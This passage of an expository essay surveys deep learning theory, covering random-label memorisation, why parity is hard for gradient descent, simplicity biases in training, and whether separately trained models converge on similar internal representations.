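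Poggio concludes more broadly that any function an AI model computes must have a compositionally sparse form, even if that form is "not explicit in the trained architecture". This is true, but we learn very little about the model from it, because the network's own arithmetic already provides such a form once we split its long sums into additions of two numbers. A lookup table for adding single digits also has one.

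Poggio also predicts that most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers can be removed with little loss of accuracy, leaving each unit with a number of connections that depends on k and not on the width of the layer. Poggio cites emerging evidence that some language models keep working after losing up to 99% of their weights. But a sparse target function doesn't guarantee a sparse network. Parity can be computed in steps that take two inputs each, yet every hidden unit in the counting network for parity needs all 100 of its inputs, and removing any one connection causes errors. Poggio's prediction therefore needs a further assumption about which solutions training tends to find.

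## Which of the possible functions training finds

Many functions fit the same training examples, and the approximation theorems do not cover which one training finds. That depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the search procedure and the data together.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. They then trained the same networks again after giving every training photograph a random label, so a frog might be labelled a truck. The runs below used none of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

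| Network | Real labels, training | Real labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing is right 10% of the time. Every network memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test, about the same as guessing. Hutter's theorem about 80 threshold units implies that weights that memorise random labels exist, and this experiment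 shows that gradient descent can find them.

The result undermines a standard explanation of generalisation. If a model can fit only a few patterns, then a good fit is evidence that the pattern is real, because the model would probably have failed to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why these large networks can't have a hidden limit of this kind. A limited network would have made many errors on the randomly labelled training set, and these networks made almost none.

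Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So a single network can both pick up the regularities in its data and memorise the exceptions.

The test scores on real labels also differ widely, although all four networks fitted the training set perfectly. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two networks do not, and they did much worse on new photographs. The architecture therefore affects which of the fitting functions training finds, even when every architecture is flexible enough to memorise the data.

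### Why parity is hard to learn

Small networks can compute parity exactly, as the two hand-built ones in the previous section did. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested whether a network could learn it from examples. They picked a secret set of positions in a string of d bits and labelled random strings by whether those positions held an odd or even number of ones. Their network had a hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to compute any such parity. It did worse as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

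Each example is an equation in which the secret positions are the unknowns, and about 40 examples are nearly always enough to find a secret set among 30 bits by Gaussian elimination. But a partly correct answer is no more accurate than guessing, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 9, a network that checks only 1 and 3 is right exactly half the time.

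Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss to differ according to which function it is supposed to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much it differs across all 2^d possible parities, and proved that the average squared difference is at most

G² / 2^d

where G reflects how strongly the weights affect the network's output. With 30 bits, the denominator is about a billion. The slope is almost the same whatever the secret set, and the noise from using a limited number of examples easily hides what little difference there is. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't solve the problem.

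This is strong evidence, but not proof, that gradient descent must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the slopes on individual examples, and conjectures that gradient descent could learn random parities in a reasonable time from carefully designed starting weights. The problem is also easier if few positions matter. A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* noted that ordinary networks learn a parity of k bits out of n in close to n^k steps. For 100 bits, that is about a million steps when three bits matter and 10²⁰ steps when ten do.

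A second experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows how much intermediate answers help. Each input was a set of k small images, each containing one straight line, and the network had to output whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. When trained only on the final answer, the network succeeded with one or two images and failed completely with three. When also trained on the slope of each line, the same kind of network learned quickly with more images. The function was the same in both cases and breaks down into easy steps, but as with Poggio's small steps, this helped only when the training data included the answers to those steps.

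### Parity in transformers

Transformers have particular trouble with parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) traced this to the shape of the loss. They used average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would alter a function's answer, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because changing any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is about 8 for telling whether most of the bits are ones, and 1 for reporting the first bit.

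Attention averages over positions, so in a basic transformer, flipping one bit of an n-bit input changes the output at other positions by only about 1/n. To compute parity, the network has to magnify these effects until each one can reverse the answer. It can do this with large weights or with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each list of numbers to a fixed spread and so enlarges small differences. Some weights do compute parity, but Hahn and Rofin proved that a random change to them, however small, will on average ruin the transformer's predictions once the inputs are long enough.

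Their experiments fit the theorem. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with string length. For three less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped suddenly, and at the same moment the output became much easier to alter with small weight changes.

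The difficulty disappears if the transformer writes down the running parity after each bit. Each step then depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next bit of the input, and the trained networks were not fragile even at lengths of around 300. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a string one position at a time, also learn parity easily. So parity is hard only for particular combinations of architecture, training method and data. Hahn and Rofin's theorem concerns the shape of the loss on very long inputs, and they did not prove anything about the path that training takes.

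### Learning a function from samples

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) looked beyond single awkward families such as parity and asked how many examples we need to learn a function if all we know is that small networks approximate it well. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, they proved that keeping the error below ε everywhere takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) examples for d inputs. With ten inputs and an error of 0.01, that is 10²⁰ examples, the same as the number of points in the grid that small networks were supposed to avoid.

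A narrow spike shows why. The function

ReLU(h − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x₁₀ − c₁₀|)

is zero except in a small region around the point c, where it rises to h. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value, so the whole function takes 21. If no example falls inside the spike, the data look exactly like data from a function that is zero everywhere, and no learning method can tell them apart. There are an enormous number of places to put the spike, and the examples would have to cover them all.

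*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) explains that about n examples are not generally enough to learn a network with n weights. For polynomials, the number of examples needed to learn a function does keep pace with the number of coefficients needed to approximate it. Networks can make small local changes with few units, which helps them approximate functions but also makes them harder to determine from data.

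*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) considers networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units, and weights no larger than 2. To learn every such network to within 1/1024 everywhere, any method would need more examples than there are atoms in the universe.

These theorems apply when the network must be accurate at every point and for every function in the class. If a low average error is enough, the spike hardly matters, because it occupies so little of the region. Grohs and Voigtlaender show that for functions that networks approximate very efficiently, about 1/ε² examples are nearly enough in principle to reach an average error of ε, however many inputs there are. For an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 examples. They don't show that any fast algorithm achieves this. The 2022 paper also doesn't rule out success on narrower classes of functions,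 if the learning method builds in knowledge of the class. So when a network learns a function of many inputs from a modest number of examples, the function must belong to a narrower class, and the learning method must be biased in a way that suits that class.

### Low frequencies first

That preference may be for functions that vary slowly. Suppose gradient descent adjusts only the readout of the 50-unit ReLU network that approximates a curve, while the hidden layer stays fixed. A wave-shaped error then shrinks at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of its frequency, so an error that oscillates ten times as fast takes about 10,000 times as many steps to remove. If training stops early, the network has learned the broad shape of the curve and little of the fine detail.

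Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks to encode curves made of straight pieces. After many training steps, the reconstructed curves were still noticeably wrong at the corners, where high frequencies matter most, and a deeper network had the same problem. A convolutional layer combined with rescaled inputs quickly gave extremely accurate results, so this preference depends on the architecture and on how the inputs are scaled. Zhao cautions that theories in which the hidden features barely change may not explain how networks learn features.

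Hahn and Rofin describe the preference for low sensitivity as the string counterpart of the preference for low frequencies that other researchers have found in other networks. Parity over all the bits is the highest-frequency function of a string of bits.

### Simple functions take up more of weight space

If we choose weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others. For example, a single threshold unit with two inputs, each −1 or 1, has two weights and a bias. If we draw all three from the same bell curve, each of the six functions that ignore at least one input (such as "always yes" or "copy the first input") comes up about 10.8% of the time. Each of the eight that use both inputs, such as "and" and "or", comes up about 4.4% of the time. "Exclusive or" never comes up, because a single unit can't compute it.

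A search that stopped at the first weights to fit the data would inherit this preference. People usually cite *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) for this idea in large networks, and it came up in the comments on *Deep learning as program synthesis*. Zach Furman, who wrote the essay, agreed that random weights strongly favour simple functions. He remembered finding the paper's experiments acceptable but had doubts about its interpretation of the theory.

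The evidence for transformers is more direct. Hahn and Rofin's proof implies that highly sensitive functions occupy only a small volume of weight space, which explains why earlier researchers had found low sensitivity in transformers with random, untrained weights. Hahn and Rofin also generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Measured on all the strings, the trained networks were less sensitive than the functions that had produced the data, and the difference was larger when they had seen fewer examples. On the strings they hadn't seen, the networks were substituting something simpler than the true function. That is a mistake when the true function is random, and Hahn and Rofin note that a preference for low sensitivity won't always help in practice.

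### Small weights

The third candidate is the size of the weights. Suppose a linear model with two weights has a single training example, with inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Gradient descent can move the weights only in the direction of the inputs, so if it starts at (0, 0), it ends at (1, 2), which is the smallest solution. If it starts at (4, −2), where the model's prediction for the example is also 0, it ends at (5, 0). For the new input (2, 1), the first solution predicts 4 and the second predicts 10. Both runs use the same loss, which has no term for the size of the weights, and they differ only in their starting point.

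Zhang and colleagues used this fact to test whether small weights explain generalisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the smallest linear solution that fits all the training labels (using similarities between images as inputs) had an error of 1.2% on new digits, which is very low for a model with nothing to prevent memorisation. When they first processed the images with a standard set of filters, the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, but the error halved. Since the solution with larger weights predicted better, Zhang and colleagues conclude that small weights are "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

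Engineers can also penalise large weights directly, a technique called weight decay. On CIFAR-10 this raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to only 86.03%. On ImageNet it raised accuracy from 59.80% to 67.18%, but training on randomly cropped and altered copies of the photographs helped more, raising accuracy to 72.95% without weight decay. Those copies add knowledge about images, such as that a slightly shifted dog is still a dog. Weight decay can matter a great deal in some cases, including a well-studied one in which a small network switches from memorising sums to computing them.

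### Furman's hypothesis

In *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), Furman gives a more ambitious answer, arguing that deep learning searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a composition of small pieces that each take only a few inputs. Every network's arithmetic has that form even before training, so Furman means a program that training creates within the network, much as an engineer configures a general-purpose chip into a specific circuit.

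The argument draws partly on approximation theory, which implies that learnable functions of many inputs must have some special structure, and that the functions for which depth helps most are built up step by step. It also draws on the algorithm-like mechanisms that researchers have found inside some trained networks. The hypothesis would also explain the results with random labels. Real photographs have regularities that a short program can exploit, so a search that favours simplicity finds that program and generalises. Random labels have no short program, so the same search eventually ends up with something like a lookup table. The ideal version of such a search, Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed, and Furman suggests that gradient descent somehow approximates it.

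Furman identifies two gaps in his own argument. The first is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously, so one can gradually change a network that runs one program into one that runs another, with no obvious point where the program changes. The second is that known methods of searching for programs take exponentially long, and nobody has explained how gradient descent would avoid this. His tentative answer relies on the fact that many different weights can have the same effect. For example, if a hidden unit is always zero, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the output. Simpler programs leave more weights free in this way, so they occupy more of weight space. He speculates that they may also lie on the way to more complex programs, so that training can build programs up in stages.

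A commenter objected that all networks of one architecture have the same number of weights, so Furman must be talking about simple functions, not short programs. Furman replied that gradient descent responds to the network's current weights, so two networks that compute the same function can still change differently under further training. The way a network computes its function therefore affects what it learns next. For example, the early and late adders compute the same sum, but they would generally no longer agree after an identical training step.

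Parity is a harder problem for the hypothesis. It has a very short program made of steps with two inputs each, but gradient descent can fail to find it. Furman adds the example of pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which also have short programs. If training could learn them from examples in a reasonable time, it would break the cryptography. So the hypothesis needs an account of which short programs training can find. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) makes some progress by proving that, for some distributions of inputs, a gradient method that trains one layer at a time learns functions that shallow networks can't express efficiently. The paper also cites earlier work in which gradient descent fails when the advantage of depth is too great.

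The same commenter also objected that if networks favoured simplicity in general, the choice of architecture and the use of altered copies of the training images shouldn't matter much, but they do. The results from Zhang and colleagues support this. Their networks all reached perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but test accuracy ranged from about 50% to 86% depending on the architecture.

Their results with kernel methods are also a problem for Furman. These methods predict from an input's similarity to stored examples, and Furman explicitly excludes them from program search. Applied to the raw pixels of CIFAR-10, a kernel method was right 54% of the time, slightly better than the two plain networks. When given the output of 32,000 random, untrained convolutional filters, it reached 83%, close to the small Inception's 85.75%. At that level of accuracy, most of the generalisation evidently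 didn't require training to discover a program. Trained networks have since become far more accurate, and Furman's idea may describe the source of that improvement, but the random-label experiment can't establish this, because a preference for low frequencies or low sensitivity would also separate real labels from random ones.

### The case against learnability

Landgrebe and Smith take nearly the opposite view in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), where they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. They agree that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but deny that a network could learn the right function for a complex system such as a human being. They note that the universal approximation theorem does not show that training will find suitable weights, and that it assumes a fixed function on a bounded region. People and their surroundings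 keep changing, so a fixed function may not exist.

Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if one history, followed for long enough, has the same averages as the whole range of possible histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5%. They argue that human behaviour is also non-ergodic, so past data never adequately represent future situations, and low error on past data does not guarantee low error in the future.

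Landgrebe and Smith are right that training may miss suitable weights, as parity and the sampling theorems show. Their argument from ergodicity is weaker. In the bet, the gambler's money is non-ergodic but the rule never changes, so a model that learned the two multipliers and their odds from past rounds would predict future rounds as well as anyone can. They warn that this simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. But then the problem comes from changing rules, not from non-ergodicity, and they would need to show that the rules change in ways no learner could anticipate.

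A model can still succeed without that guarantee. The counting program from the first section fits the same single-digit sums as the table, and it also works on 12 + 7. Whether a learner can handle new situations depends on which of the fitting functions it has found, but Landgrebe and Smith don't distinguish between these functions in their argument.

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens that their training data did not contain. Taken literally, this is false. Even with ten plausible choices for each token, there are 10²⁰ possible passages of twenty tokens, far more than any training set contains, so language models constantly deal with new sequences. Landgrebe and Smith also acknowledge that models show measurable, though more modest, performance on tests designed to exclude material from the training data. They may have a deeper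 kind of novelty in mind, but they give no way to measure it.

Parity counts against their account as well as Furman's. A secret parity is a fixed rule on a bounded set of inputs, with unlimited examples from an unchanging distribution, so it has all the stability that they say complex systems lack. Yet gradient descent can fail to learn it, while succeeding on photographs of animals and vehicles, for which nobody has written down the rule.

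## One function, many internal representations

When training finds a function that works, many different hidden layers could be computing it. For example, the late adder from the first section has hidden activity (a, b), and its readout adds the two numbers with weights (1, 1). Let Q be the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), whose inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the hidden activity by Q changes it to (a − b, b), and multiplying the readout weights by the inverse changes them to (1, 2). With inputs 3 and 4, the hidden activity is (−1, 4), and the output is −1 + 2 × 4 = 7, as before.

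The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) now produce the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (−1, 1). By the rough measure from the first section, their similarity is −1, compared with 0 in the late adder and 1 in the early adder. Replacing the −1 in Q with any number c makes the hidden activity (a + cb, b) and the similarity c, and readout weights of (1, 1 − c) still produce a + b.

Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that solves a given task in such a network. For a task that links items to their positions in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve it perfectly while the items' hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between the patterns then reflect the elephant and not the hierarchy. They also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for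 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still put every training image in the same class as before.

The analysis covers all weights that solve the task, whether or not gradient descent would ever reach them, and ordinary training is not expected to produce an elephant. The analysis still affects how researchers can interpret hidden activity. Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by testing how well a linear formula predicts the activity of one from the activity of the other. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, the score depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two networks computed the same function. They also trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden layer and then let the weights drift among solutions. The decoder soon failed, although the network's outputs for the training data had not changed.

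### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Good performance on new data doesn't narrow the choice, because a linear network's error on any data depends only on the product W₂W₁. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't narrow it either, for the same reason. Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activity multiplies any error in the readout weights, and the readout weights multiply any error in the hidden activity, so a robust network has to keep both small. Suppose every weight of an adder receives independent noise with variance σ². Averaged over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the squared error is

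σ² (average |h|² + |W₂|²)

plus a small term that is the same for every adder with two hidden units. Here |h|² is the sum of the squared hidden activities, and |W₂|² is the sum of the squared readout weights. The table gives the errors for four adders as multiples of the noise variance.

| Hidden activity | Readout weights | Similarity of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Error from input noise | Error from weight noise |
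|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| a + b, b | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| a − b, b | 1, 2 | −1 | 2 | 6.5 |
| a + b, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No adder can do better than the last one, whose hidden layer keeps only the sum. Spreading the sum over both units works equally well, but it leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. Braun and colleagues proved more generally that weight noise in two-layer linear networks favours solutions in which the training data fully determine the similarities between hidden patterns. They call such representations task-specific. In these solutions to the hierarchy task, items close in the hierarchy had similar hidden patterns.

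They checked the idea in ReLU networks by altering trained digit classifiers without changing their outputs, for example by adding hidden units that had no effect on the readout. As noise was added to the weights, the altered networks usually lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units lost less accuracy than those with other additions because the noise in the duplicates partly averaged out.

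Ordinary training doesn't usually add noise to the weights, but it may have a similar effect. Starting from small weights, as Braun and colleagues did with their digit classifier, tends to lead to solutions with small weights and task-specific representations. (Weights that tolerate noise also need fewer bits to write down.) This bias in training would help explain why trained networks have orderly representations, even though the function itself doesn't require them.

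### Equal and nearly equal predictions

An adder's single output reveals little about its hidden layer, while a model that assigns probabilities to thousands of tokens reveals more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models whose last step compares a vector f(x) for the input with a vector g(y) for each possible answer:

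p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Language models such as GPT-2 and many image classifiers have this form. Taking the logarithm and subtracting the value for some reference answer y₀ gives

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If f(x) consists of M numbers, then M of these equations, for M suitable answers, are enough to calculate f(x) from the probabilities and the answer vectors. A second model with exactly the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so f(x) = A f′(x), where f′(x) is the second model's vector and A is a single invertible matrix for all inputs. This theorem, which comes from earlier work, requires the vectors for inputs and answers to vary in all M dimensions (the diversity condition). GPT-2 easily has enough answers for this, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers.

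Exact equality is therefore quite informative. If the days of the week lie on a circle in one model's final layer, they must lie on a circle or an ellipse in the other's. The theorem covers only the last representation before the output, and proving anything similar for earlier layers is an open problem.

Separately trained models never produce exactly the same output probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that models with nearly the same probabilities can still have very different internal representations. In a simple version of their construction, six labels have vectors of length ρ, evenly spaced around a circle, and each image has a vector of length 1 that points towards its label. A second model puts the labels in a different order around the circle and moves each label's images with it. In both models, when an image's vector points straight at its label, each neighbouring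 label gets e^(−ρ/2) times the probability of the right one. The models disagree about which labels are next most probable, but with ρ = 18 those labels are only about 0.0001 times as probable as the right one, so the KL divergence between the models is small. Increasing ρ makes it smaller without moving the images' vectors, and for a suitable reordering no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

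When Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs of models and raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for representations that differ only by a linear map, stayed at about 0.001. So if every input has a single correct label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have very different final layers.

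Text should constrain a model more than this, because a good model has to get the relative probabilities of often several plausible next tokens right. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that usually only a few are plausible, and the KL divergence gives almost no weight to the rest. They defined another distance between models, based on the log-probabilities of both likely and unlikely answers, and proved that models close by this measure have similar representations. The guarantee holds only at very small distances, though, and their models trained on CIFAR-10 were not close enough for it to apply.

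Those CIFAR-10 models show that training can produce swapped arrangements too. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a final representation of just two numbers, so that they could plot it. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. However, their predictions were not nearly identical, since the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1. Swaps may also be rarer in ordinary networks, whose representations have hundreds of dimensions, so a cluster can be close to many others.

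A second experiment suggests that wider networks agree more with each other. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane by their direction from the centre. They trained twenty at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. The wider networks had more similar representations, and their probabilities were closer under the new distance. The results also varied less between runs for wider networks.

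### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so a researcher can look at the entire representation.

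The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures without a set target. The site showed a user 15 pictures, the user chose the ones that looked interesting, and the software made altered copies of the networks that generated them, changing weights and sometimes adding units or connections. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into regular layers, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull picture.

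The evolved network has left-right symmetry from its early layers onwards, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final picture. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, such as the two halves of a face, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

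Some of the disorder might appear only in individual units and not in combinations of them, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at combinations and changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained in these tests and when they used only ReLU units. They found similar contrasts in two other Picbreeder images.

They think the order of discovery matters. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th steps of breeding, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. Gradient descent was instead trained on the finished picture from the start. But gradient descent may not be the main cause, because an earlier experiment used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce fixed target images and produced more bloated networks than the originals. Breeding also creates offspring by changing a network's weights. If small changes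 ruined a picture, users would have had few attractive offspring to choose from, so breeding may have favoured tidy networks for much the same reason that weight noise does in Braun and colleagues' theorem.

The skull networks show that even a complete record of a network's outputs may not reveal how well organised the network is internally. They are much weaker evidence about large models. The trained network was trained on only one picture, so there were no other faces for which a general mechanism for symmetry would have been useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify how a network represents the two halves, and leave that experiment to future work. The comparison also starts from a striking Picbreeder success, and both networks are tiny compared with a language model.

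For larger models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence of fracture. The 2020 language model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. They take this as clear evidence that it used different mechanisms for different objects. Its successor GPT-4 handled both, but they note that it might still be fractured and simply have better coverage. Wrong answers are also inconclusive, because a single mechanism might fail on unfamiliar wording.

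Kumar and colleagues also distinguish good organisation from compression. The shortest possible network for one picture of a skull might have no separate control for the jaw or an eye, because neither has to move in a single picture. A preference for short descriptions would favour reusing one mechanism for both halves of the face, but it wouldn't necessarily separate the features someone might later want to change.

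### Training for regular hidden activity

If the usual loss leaves the hidden layer undetermined, one remedy is to add a term to the loss. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) did this by training a second network to compress the first network's hidden activity into two or four numbers and then reconstruct it. Two of the four researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull paper. The first network's loss included the reconstruction error, so the first network had to solve its task with hidden activity that the second could compress. The second network learned only from the activity it already reconstructed best, because otherwise it might have adapted to the irregular parts instead of pushing the first network to change them.

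On a Picbreeder butterfly, the method produced hidden units that were visibly more symmetrical than those from ordinary training. Results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The comparison was made by eye, without a numerical score for how well organised a network was.

The second test, which did have a score, used grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, a kind of clock arithmetic. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. With the best version of the new method added, it took 8,000. Without weight decay, the new method reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, though two of its eight runs never reached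 99%, and another version succeeded in only one of eight.

A second network left at its random starting weights also helped in some cases, reducing the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 in one of them. So part of the gain came simply from forcing the hidden activity into a few dimensions. The step counts also exclude the training of the second network. Still, the butterfly shows that gradient descent can reach tidier representations than it usually does, without anything like Picbreeder's open-ended search.

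Nobody has yet tried the method on a large language model, and it isn't clear how much large models need it. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found that language models represent days of the week and colours as orderly curves. They also cite a 2026 study in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have more regular representations of well-covered topics than of rare ones.

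### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that separately trained models develop related representations despite this freedom. Their Platonic representation hypothesis, as quoted in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects we see are shadows of ideal forms.

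The main test in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, the test compared the ten other images with the most similar representations in a vision model to the ten whose captions had the most similar representations in a language model, and counted how many images were in both groups. Better language models agreed more with vision models. Because the two kinds of model take different inputs, they can't be computing the same function, so any agreement must come from their data and training.

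Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the width and depth of large models inflate such scores. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the samples give unrelated representations higher scores as the number of units grows relative to the number of samples. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, pairing each image with a random one, and repeated the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They then counted only similarity above nearly all the shuffled scores.

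After this correction, the trend in the whole-pattern measures largely disappeared. For one of them, CKA, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, although the models matched only in which samples were close, not in how close they were. Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge, and named this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

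*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on them. The paper therefore added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the samples in each model, then counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, and the scores rose and fell almost exactly with those for shared neighbours.

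They then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two models. At one strict setting, a 1% difference cut a link's weight to about 37%, and both the local and the global scores fell to less than 6% of their original values. A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, so the stronger evidence is that the advantage of larger models also shrank as the test got stricter. The models appear to place roughly the same things close together, but not at the same distances.

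The similarity between vision and language models may be coarser than it looks in small tests. With only 1,024 samples, a picture's nearest neighbours may be poor matches because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with larger collections. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 samples, but 0.8% among 15 million, which is still far above chance. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, didn't show this drop. For a photograph of a car, a vision model's nearest neighbours might be other cars in the same pose, while a language model's might be captions about the same make of car.

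Agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, always taking the nearest 1% of samples. So the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that the benefit of better language models levelled off with recent ones. Their results affect how to read both earlier papers, because those papers used the original 1,024 samples. Ten neighbours is about 1% of that collection, so what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement may be agreement about categories.

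Other researchers have tested a stronger claim, that one can translate between two models' representations using only their internal geometry, without matched examples. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) cites successful translations between models and applies the idea to brain scans, using rotations to align recordings from people who had viewed different images. Koepke and colleagues reply that the results for images and text come from restricted settings, such as collections with only a hundred categories, and don't hold for large, varied ones. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats the choice of test as part of the question, and describes what two models share by the set of tests they pass. Its theorems predict how these tests relate, but several of the predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet the theorems' assumptions.

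Finally, some of the similarity between models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Models with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in wide networks, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. But if the comparison holds, the transformer design makes models look alike, and training makes them less alike overall, even though they learn from similar text.

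## Why predicting data and compressing it are equivalent

A short proof of the compression claim turns any set of probabilities into a code and any code into a set of probabilities. It works for every predictor, from a lookup table to a neural network, because it uses only the probabilities.

### From code lengths to probabilities and back

A code assigns each possible message its own string of zeros and ones, or codeword. When codewords follow each other without gaps, the receiver has to know where each one ends. The receiver can always tell if no codeword is the beginning of another. For the letters A, B, C and D, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property. A receiver who gets 0110 can only read it as 0 followed by 110, which is AC.

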